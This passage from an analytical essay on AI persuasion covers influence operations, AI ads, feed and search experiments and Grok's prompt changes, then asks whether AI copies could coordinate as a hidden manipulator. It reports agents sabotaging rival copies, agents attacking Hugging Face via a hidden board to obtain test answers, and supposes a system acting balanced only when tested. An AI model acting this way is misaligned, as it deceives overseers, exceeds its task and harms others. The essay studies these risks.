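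Opinions can also change a good deal when the average change is zero. If each party's AI talked only to the half of the country that already leaned its way, the two halves would at first be almost 26 points further apart, but the national average would not move. This is quite likely if the people who answer each party's AI are its supporters. Competition between equal rivals would then prevent either party from steering the country but leave it more divided.

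The same study offers some support for the amplification claim. The models had far more influence when researchers told them to argue a side than when they discussed the subject without that instruction, so most of their influence came from a human decision to persuade.

### A fake think tank and seven fake journalists

Covert propagandists care less about honesty or the law than campaigns do, so they might get more out of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

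The Russian operation ran an organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who employed them. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but it also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research rather than AI output, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but they used it most for writing internal reports, according to the OpenAI statement quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*.

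The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and draft emails pitching them to editors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation also produced batches of social media comments, which drew little response.

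OpenAI rated both on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The Iranian operation scored 4. The Russian one scored 5, the highest OpenAI had ever given, because politicians in several countries had apparently commented in public on its material. The scale tracks how far an operation's material travels, so a high score is good evidence of reach but not of persuasion.

Both operations found an audience by getting their material into established outlets, which already had readers, so AI doesn't seem to have supplied that reach. The Iranian comments, which had no such help, did not find a comparable audience. AI saved the operators writing and office work, and let a small team pass for seven foreign correspondents. This is weak amplification, meaning similar influence for less effort, and people chose the aims throughout.

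The operators' own claims of success are also unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that the Russians asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had nothing to do with them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* notes that internal reports on the Iranian side appear to have exaggerated the results with misleading calculations. Elkus described Russian spies telling their superiors what they wanted to hear about Ukraine. AI made it easier for these propagandists to do the same, so it may have added to the friction that he expects to defeat grand plans.

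### AI-made advertising in the midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million showing AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Its researchers explain in Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026) that they rely on news coverage and trained students to spot the advertisements, because many carry no label. The true total is almost certainly higher, since this method can miss some advertisements.

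The figure covers very different uses of AI. Some advertisements showed politicians doing things they never did. One supporting Ken Paxton in the Texas Republican Senate primary showed his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Other advertisements used AI to fill out a crowd or improve a picture. In every case, most of the money bought television time and social media space, which campaigns were buying long before AI. The $187 million therefore shows how common AI-made footage has become, but not how much persuasion AI added.

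AI has clearly made some footage cheaper. The advertising producer Fred Davis, quoted in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), says that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. Poorer campaigns can now afford elaborate scenes, such as the Trojan horse full of opponents in one Michigan candidate's advertisement. But the result is still an attack advertisement, and viewers have already seen hundreds of those.

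More than 90 per cent of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists interviewed in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) saw no clear effect on voters. One of them, the Democrat Basil Smikle, thought many of the ads were too absurd to work. A programmer in Dallas said the ads made him think the campaign did not care about what it was doing. If many voters react like him, putting little effort into a message makes it less persuasive, because people judge whether a speaker is serious partly by the effort they make. Paxton's Democratic opponent in November, James Talarico, seems to have counted on this, since he ended his ads by saying that humans had made them.

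Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, though, so the results do not show that the advertisements failed. Paxton beat Cornyn in the primary and then lost to Talarico, with AI-made attacks in both contests, and we cannot tell from either result what the attacks contributed. Ordinary advertising has such small effects that we would not expect to see them in an election result. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

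Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NHPR that the next step will be AI-made advertisements targeted at individuals based on their online behaviour, which he expects to work better. The experiments give little reason to agree, at least for conversations, because tailoring added half a point or less on average.

### The argument over the missing effect

By the autumn of 2026, AI was beating champion debaters in experiments but had no obvious success in politics. Three writers offered different explanations for the gap.

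Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He cites the published version of the cost estimate, $48 to $75, as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap in theory. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and argues that getting someone's attention is harder and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future and to limit good uses of AI, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories, as well as bad ones.

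Tadepalli goes further and argues that the effect does not appear in the real world at all. He points out that in an experiment AI can write long, coherent paragraphs for participants who trust it by default, whereas a canvasser has little time to speak before the door closes. He also thinks that people who volunteer for such studies may hold their opinions loosely. His evidence includes the midterms, the poor response to chatbot texts, and hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China without visibly convincing anyone.

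The response rates are stronger evidence than Tadepalli's argument from opinion polls, because they directly measure a step in the process. He reasons that Republicans would have beaten their polls if AI advertising had worked, whereas the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. But polls go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error would hide any plausible effect of AI advertising. Tadepalli also relies on OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. He concludes that such operations never find a real audience, but the Russian operation had scored 5 a month before he wrote. Nobody has shown that the Russian operation changed opinions, however.

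The third account comes from the research organisation Forethought. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. The next levels up are the best human persuaders and then superpersuasion, which means ability well beyond theirs.

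Linch's estimate seems to contradict the result of the contest with the debaters because he is measuring something broader. He includes building relationships, capturing attention, shaping what people believe everyone else believes, and even founding religions. A system could win every typed argument and still be poor at most of these. Linch also gives more weight to AI's small visible effect in the world than to the experiments, and describes his uncertainty as moderate. His estimate is a considered judgement, and it could easily be a whole tier too low if AI's abilities are slow to show up in the world.

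### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from Zurich experimented on people who had not agreed to take part, secretly running accounts written by GPT-4o on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds better than about 98 per cent of the forum's real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where hired raters judged arguments the same model wrote for such posts, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

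The result is evidence against the view that AI persuades only paid participants who know they are in a study. It does not rebut Simon's argument, because people who post on the forum already supply what he says is scarce: they want a reply, read it, and are open to changing their minds. The 98th percentile is also less impressive than it sounds, since many of the human comments were presumably written in a minute or two.

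Linch was more struck by the lying. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. He argues that this makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI to seize power would lie too. The lying could also help explain the result, since an invented life story lets the AI claim whatever authority would support its argument.

Posing as a human does not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive by itself. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots that said they were AI were as persuasive as those that claimed to be another participant. If the lies on Reddit mattered, it was probably because they made the speaker seem to have relevant experience. The earlier finding that invented facts brought no advantage does not settle this, because those models lied about the world rather than about themselves. Ethical rules prevent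 most researchers from testing whether invented personal experience persuades people, which is one reason to think published experiments understate what a dishonest user could do.

### Would anyone notice?

Campaigns have also had little practice. The chatbots that texted voters in 2026 were among the first of their kind, and CBS News describes the technique as experimental. Most of the AI money went on video, although the experiments found AI's advantage in conversation. The midterms therefore mostly tested AI video, and the experiments had given no special reason to expect much from it. Practice may improve the results, but it won't make many more people want to discuss politics with a party's chatbot.

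Successful influence is also hard to detect. OpenAI can report only operations that use its own models, and only those it catches. People persuaded by propaganda in a trusted newspaper think they made up their own minds. Even the people running an open campaign would struggle to tell whether it had worked. At a response rate of 1.7 per cent, the formula predicts a shift of about 0.2 points straight after the conversations, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

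So the lack of a detectable effect is roughly what we would expect from the experiments, given how few people AI reached in 2026. Tadepalli's evidence counts strongly against the idea that AI is already shifting national opinion by several points. It is weak evidence about whether AI persuades people who do listen, because so few were listening. But the difficulty of detecting an effect is not evidence that there is a hidden one, since the polls would look the same if a campaign had changed nobody's mind.

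A campaign could learn much more by having its chatbot text a random half of its list and then surveying both halves, including the people who never replied. That would measure the combined effect of reach, persuasion and decay in the presence of the other party's messages. If the two halves differed by more than the formula predicts, either the people who replied were passing the arguments on or the chatbot was more persuasive than in the laboratory. A smaller difference would suggest that the experiments had overestimated its effect, as Tadepalli believes.

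## Influence through feeds, search results and AI assistants

A political party that texts a million voters depends on some of them replying, whereas the owner of a search engine, social media feed or popular AI assistant already has users. The system chooses which posts they see or answers their questions, and one design decision affects all of them at once. Such a system could therefore shift opinion much more than a campaign's chatbot, even if each exposure persuades less than a long argument.

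Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear among its search results, illustrate that reach. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans whose searches were recorded by a browser extension for two weeks. About 42 per cent of the searches triggered a summary, which the extension hid from some participants, chosen at random. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results when they could see the summary and 0.61 when it was hidden. Participants whose summaries were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches. People therefore see summaries without seeking them out, and seeing one makes them less likely to open a page that might disagree with it.

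### Three ways to change a feed

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, for three months. The experiment covered more than 20,000 people on each platform. The users who were moved saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

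Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects it has already had. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They assigned the feeds at random, so some users had to turn the algorithm on, some had to turn it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

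Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, just as on Facebook, but turning it on moved people to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

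The algorithm showed people 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. It also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Some of the people who turned it on started following conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feeds too. This would explain why turning the algorithm off did so little, since people still followed the accounts they had added while it was on. It also fits an earlier experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm.

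The result is less secure than one based on all 4,965 participants would be, because the main comparisons rest on the roughly 1,200 people, about a quarter of the total, who had been using the chronological feed. They had deliberately switched away from X's default setting, and may react to an algorithm differently from people who never changed it. The shift also seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and independents.

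Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed what X's algorithm showed people instead of switching it on or off (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). For ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans used X through a browser extension. An AI model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence, and flagged any post that contained at least four. Participants saw their usual feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension either moved flagged posts far down their feeds or added extra ones.

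People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the changes made no significant difference to how much they used it. A platform could perhaps make a similar change without losing many users or attracting much attention.

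A browser extension affected feelings towards the other party in one week, while X's own algorithm did not in seven. But the extension removed about 91 per cent of hostile posts from people's feeds, a much more drastic and better-aimed change than swapping one general-purpose feed for another. Piccardi and colleagues also surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the two-degree change may not have lasted. The Facebook result is good evidence that a chronological feed won't quickly undo an algorithm's influence, but poor evidence that the algorithm never had any.

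### Search results and the summaries above them

The psychologist Robert Epstein has argued for more than a decade that a search engine could swing elections by ranking pages that favour one candidate higher. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested whether repetition strengthens the effect, using data from 528 undecided American voters who used an imitation of Google in May 2016. The number of people inclined to vote for the favoured candidate rose by 14.3 per cent after one biased search (from 100 supporters to about 114, for example) and by a total of 22.6 per cent after three. When a simulated voice assistant gave biased answers instead, support nearly doubled.

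Effects of this size are unlikely in a real election. The researchers excluded everyone who had already decided, asked about voting immediately after the search, and did not publish their plan in advance. Real voters also hear about candidates from many other sources. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) found that bias in a list of results predicted opinion changes only when people clicked through to an article. A biased ranking seems to change opinions mainly by affecting which side people read.

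An AI summary can influence people even if they don't click on any search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans an imitation search page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone given the same topic saw the same 12 results, evenly split between benefits, harms and neutral information. Most people also saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

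The summaries moved attitudes by almost 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Champion debaters achieved roughly the same shift in a conversation of about 14 minutes, though people probably care less about sweeteners than about government policy. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

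Everything in the summaries also appeared in the results below them, so people who saw no summary could read the same information. The effect therefore came entirely from selective presentation.

People's existing knowledge offers some protection, as Mercier's account would predict. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), biased AI search answers strongly affected opinions about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference, but had less effect on people who already knew about the system. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research on ordinary search results, which mostly sway people without strong opinions.

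### Suggestions while writing

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran an early experiment with 1,506 people, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which an AI assistant made biased suggestions while people wrote about whether social media is good for society. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

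Some of the same researchers have since confirmed this with more people and more serious subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. If someone typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the American constitution. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

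The suggestions had less influence when people read them as a fixed text. A likely reason, according to *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with AI stop searching their own memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ideas on the screen. A woman who would have written about a wrongful conviction in her town may instead spend the time improving a suggested sentence about constitutional law. However, even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's view, so using the AI's words in their essays cannot be the whole explanation.

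Unusually, warnings did not help, whether people received them before or after writing. In Epstein and Robertson (2016), a notice about biased search results cut the results' effect on voting preferences from 39.0 per cent to 22.1 per cent, and a more forceful notice cut it to 13.8 per cent. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave people some protection in conversations with a persuasive chatbot. Perhaps people find it easier to discount somebody else's argument than one they have just helped to write.

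In all these search and writing experiments, researchers deliberately made the system one-sided. An ordinary assistant is usually much less biased, so the results suggest what a company could do with its assistant more than what assistants do to their users now.

### How alike the assistants are

If most assistants gave the same answers, switching from one to another would offer little protection. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave 25 AI models 100 open-ended requests and found that different models' answers were 71 to 82 per cent similar on average, on a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

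Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will score as fairly similar on this measure. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level that had counted as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original research passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models the metaphor question, and 80.5 per cent of the answers used the river.

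There is also some evidence that AI models share political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in role-playing scenarios about subjects such as unions and free healthcare. Seven leaned left, while Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, was close to the centre. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues and found that all nine leaned the same way on eight of the issues.

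The models' political lean also depends on the task. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models agreed most with left-wing Swiss parties on a general questionnaire, but with centrist parties when they voted on actual Swiss referendums. When models summarised evenly balanced sets of news articles in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), Google's Gemma models mostly produced right-leaning summaries, while the smaller versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, leaned left.

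An assistant may also give different answers to different people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. The models' answers were closer to the Democratic ones on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. That fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the questioner began with "As a conservative Republican". Introducing the questioner as a progressive Democrat made much less difference. When the questioner gave no introduction, the models usually indicated that the questioner wanted the Democratic answer, so part of their apparent lean may come from treating the questioner as a left-leaning academic.

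This counts against the idea that assistants push everyone in one direction. An assistant that agrees with conservatives when it talks to them would leave a country's opinions roughly unchanged, or perhaps more divided. But few people state their party before asking a question, and party is a poor guide to what someone wants to hear about a local planning dispute. Assistants are most likely to lean the same way with everyone on subjects like that, where people are also easiest to influence.

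### When the owner changes the answers

Grok is the clearest case of a developer changing an assistant's political answers. Like other assistants, it follows a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer can rewrite at any time without retraining the model. In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped giving results that said Musk and Trump spread misinformation. One of xAI's founders said an employee had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*).

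Bigger changes came that summer, often after Musk complained in public about Grok's answers. The New York Times measured their effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, according to the Times findings quoted by FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that one change led Grok to name falling birth rates as the greatest threat to civilisation, and that later changes moved Grok back towards neutral.

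The case shows that an owner can quickly change what an assistant tells its users about politics, but also that the method was imprecise in 2025. The instructions moved many answers in the opposite direction from what Musk wanted, and during the same period Grok praised Hitler, which xAI had to correct. Grok 4, released that July, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, although The Decoder found no instruction to do so in its system prompt, so some of the slant may have been unintended.

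Apparently no one has studied whether any of this changed users' opinions. The publicity may have limited the effect, since a reputation for bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. Reporters could reconstruct the changes fairly easily because the same prompt applied to every user. A company that wanted to avoid detection could vary the slant from user to user, or build it in during training, which would leave no instructions to compare.

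### Campaigns that court the chatbots

People other than their owners also influence what assistants say. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes American campaigns that monitored chatbots' answers in 2026 and tried to improve them. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, built a system called CampSight to do this. CampSight showed that chatbots had trouble answering questions about a seat on the Denver area's transit board, and sometimes said it was not a real office. One candidate responded by getting profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents, so that the site would list the race.

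Chatbots draw on websites that the chatbots' owners do not control, and consultants now advise candidates to make sure they appear on Wikipedia and Reddit. Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may well be right about minor offices, where a single new page can supply most of the information available to a chatbot. A presidential candidate could change little this way, because so many other people have already written about the race.

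This gives rivals a way to counter a slanted assistant that they would not have against a slanted television channel. It works only while the owner lets the assistant use those sources impartially, and propagandists can use it too. The Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under invented names was trying to reach human readers, but a chatbot might also draw on such articles.

### A shared lean without a goal

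A system can shift the opinions of millions of people in the same direction without having that as a goal. Suppose the assistant in the town with the planning dispute got most of its information about data centres from the industry's press releases. Its answers would favour the new building, and residents might become more supportive, but the system would not be aiming for that result. Its answers would stay the same if the council rejected the building, whereas a manipulator would respond to the defeat, perhaps by trying another argument or turning residents against the councillors who voted no.

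X's algorithm may be an example of influence without a goal. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that the platform already favoured right-wing posts when it introduced an algorithmic feed in 2016, years before Musk bought it. The algorithm strongly favours posts that attract likes and comments, and conservative activists may simply have been good at writing them, though Musk's preferences could have played a part by 2023. In Grok's case, a person clearly did want the change.

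Influence of this kind could still be large, because people keep returning to the same system and the effect has less chance to fade. Khetan and Khetan cite a survey in which 52 per cent of American adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT. If half the country used one assistant, and it kept their opinions on some issue two points from where they would otherwise be, the national average would shift by one point. About the same shift would remain ten months after half the country had talked to the chatbot that beat the debaters. The two-point figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the lasting effect of an ordinary assistant's lean.

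Like the imaginary Instagram feed, a political slant that nobody chose is evidence against the strict claim that AI only amplifies human manipulation, but it isn't evidence of a single, coordinated AI manipulator. The system doesn't conceal an accidental slant, so the company can try to correct it once someone has measured it. A system with a political goal would have reason to give balanced answers whenever it detected a test and slanted ones otherwise. Every copy would have to do the same, because one that gave slanted answers during a test could expose the others.

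## Whether many AI systems could act as one

An assistant with a political goal would run as thousands or millions of copies, all of which would have to keep the goal, pursue it in compatible ways and hide it from testers. Human organisations are bad at staying this united, but only some of the reasons apply to software.

### Why large groups of people pull apart

Suppose a minister wants 1,000 local officials to blame hoarders for a bread shortage that the ministry caused. The officials depend on the minister for their jobs, but they live among their neighbours, so some repeat the story without conviction and others quietly admit the truth. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting subordinates to do what their superior wants when their interests or information differ. The minister cannot listen to 1,000 conversations, and the officials will report that the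 campaign is going well even if it isn't.

A thousand people cannot all talk everything over with one another. Ten people form 45 pairs, but 1,000 form 499,500, so large organisations send orders and reports through layers of managers. If each of five layers passed on 90 per cent of what mattered, only about 59 per cent would reach the bottom. Officials in regions with a good harvest may also want a different story from those in regions without one, and the two groups may start to undermine each other. Any of the thousand could also leak the minister's instructions to a newspaper.

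Copies of an AI model avoid some of these difficulties. They share the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds, and no copy has a family or career to protect. One copy can record what it has learned in a database, where a thousand others can read it immediately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that people may spend a long time in meetings before starting work, whereas for AI agents, passing on information takes about as much work as acting on it.

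### Same weights, different orders

Copies of the same AI model may not pursue the same goal, because each copy also follows its own instructions. Anthropic's researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over the next four hours, copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another copy's work.

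The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model. In 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, one of the newest, the conflict ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Ability alone does not explain the difference, since the most capable models often locked their rivals out before negotiating.

The experiment shows that copies of a model will not cooperate merely because they are copies. This is a problem for the idea that many copies could act as a single manipulator, because ordinary assistants constantly receive conflicting instructions. One copy may help a tenant write to a landlord while another helps the landlord reply. For the copies to act as one, training would have to give them all a goal that outweighed their users' requests. The experiment did not test whether a model could have such a goal.

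### The chance that somebody talks

Large conspiracies are fragile for a simple mathematical reason. Take 1,000 conspirators who each have a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting in any year, and assume that each decides independently. The chance that all of them stay loyal is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one defection is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

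Over ten years, the chance that at least one conspirator defects rises above 99.99 per cent. To keep that chance down to 1 per cent a year, each conspirator's annual chance of defecting would have to be a hundred times lower, at one in 100,000.

Identical copies do not decide independently. In the extreme case where all 1,000 always do the same thing, there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that they all defect, and otherwise none does. The average is one defector a year, the same as for the 1,000 people. But at least one of the people defects in most years, while the copies go a thousand years on average before they all defect at once and the conspiracy collapses.

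Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they have different conversations. A copy that hides its goal in most conversations might reveal it when a lawyer asks an odd question in Welsh. If this happened in one conversation in ten million, an assistant with a million conversations a day would reveal its goal about every ten days. The variety of situations therefore matters more than the number of copies, and a popular assistant encounters an enormous variety. A single revelation might not expose much, though, because the lawyer would probably take it for an ordinary chatbot error.

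Investigators can also put the same question to a model 10,000 times, changing the wording slightly and starting from a blank memory each time, which they cannot do with a person. Being identical may keep all the copies loyal, but it also means that if investigators find a question that makes one copy reveal the goal, the same question will probably work on the rest.

Some evidence suggests that copies of an AI system fail together. Anthropic had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do well if they all cooperate but each is tempted to betray the others. Although the copies could talk to one another, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group of AI agents could similarly turn against people suddenly, because something in their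 shared surroundings could set off the same bad behaviour in all of them, even without a long-standing secret goal.

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and organised themselves into teams without being told to, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Anderson says there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the attack. If each of 300 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none would do so would have been about 5 per cent.

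That silence is weaker evidence of unity than it seems. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat on its task. The group may therefore have included few agents inclined to object. Still, nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, so the attack is evidence against the strict claim that a person or organisation wants every large effect AI has. Its aim was very narrow, though, as the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

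### A thousand agents and one theorem

The best evidence that copies of an AI system can carry out a long plan together comes from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with every step written out so that a program can check it. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded once they had a shared platform that mapped which statements depended on which, so that any agent could see what needed proving next.

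Anthropic soon repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, no specialised platform and almost no human involvement. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic appointed one agent to lead the other 999 and supplied 60 statements to prove, but did not tell the leader how to run the project. Within ten minutes the leader had built a shared database for assigning tasks, posting plans, exchanging notes and recording finished work.

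The leader first put 16 or 17 helpers on each statement. After about 27 minutes they had proved three. The leader then set aside the 47 that looked too hard and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes and returned to the hard ones. By then the helpers were increasingly creating subtasks and taking them on without waiting for orders. One agent had estimated a less than 1 per cent chance of finishing the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. The leader eventually assigned it to about 750 helpers, who broke it into 2,418 subtasks and finished it. The whole proof took 28.7 hours.

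Even if they all agreed, a research institute would need months to move 750 mathematicians onto a new problem. The agents had a head start because Anthropic gave them 47 results from the September project, but slow communication and reluctance clearly limited the agents much less than they limit people.

A manipulator would also have to keep its story consistent across a huge number of conversations, and there is some evidence that agents can keep large bodies of work consistent. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes how the company's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of checked code. Thousands of its definitions and theorems depend on one another, and Axiom's staff had doubted that these connections would survive. The company imposed only a loose hierarchy on the agents, which found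 much of the work themselves.

Adding more agents brings diminishing returns. Understanding AI cites an estimate by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who uses a formula that economists apply to human teams. In this formula, N agents do as much work as N^λ agents that never get in each other's way, and λ is 1 for a perfectly divisible task. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of one recent OpenAI model, about the same as for people. At those values, 1,000 agents do as much work as roughly 30 to 130 agents that never get in each other's way.

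Persuasion may divide more easily than this. A copy talking to one person hardly interferes with a copy talking to another, so λ for the conversations should be close to 1. Planning the campaign is harder to divide, because all the copies need the same plan and a person or system has to notice when it is failing.

### Teams that get in their own way

Coordination can make AI agents worse at a task. Kim and Liu (2026) tested 180 arrangements of agents in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. Working together greatly improved the agents' performance on tasks that could be done in parallel, but reduced it on tasks in which each step depended on the one before.

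Anthropic's researchers saw similar trouble when they asked groups of up to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Older models wrote conflicting code and then abandoned it. Most newer models avoided conflicts by hardly touching one another's work, and only Sonnet 5 shared files and still finished most of what it started. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

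Some of these failures, and their remedies, are familiar from human offices. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how agents at the software company Cursor built the same feature in two places without knowing it, or blocked each other with competing edits when they knew their work overlapped. Cursor had the agents record their decisions in shared documents and had a neutral agent settle disputes. The new system then passed every test on a task that had bogged down the old one.

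Pooling information seems to be harder. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the right one. For most models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups tended to settle on what every agent already believed.

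Each group of AI systems had the decisive facts among its members, but the groups that chose wrongly did not share those facts or did not give them enough weight. This is a small-scale version of Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, so this limit may not last. While it does, it would hamper a manipulator that needed to learn from its copies. One copy might discover that farmers in a certain valley hate a slogan that works everywhere else, and the others might keep using it there.

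### From proofs to people

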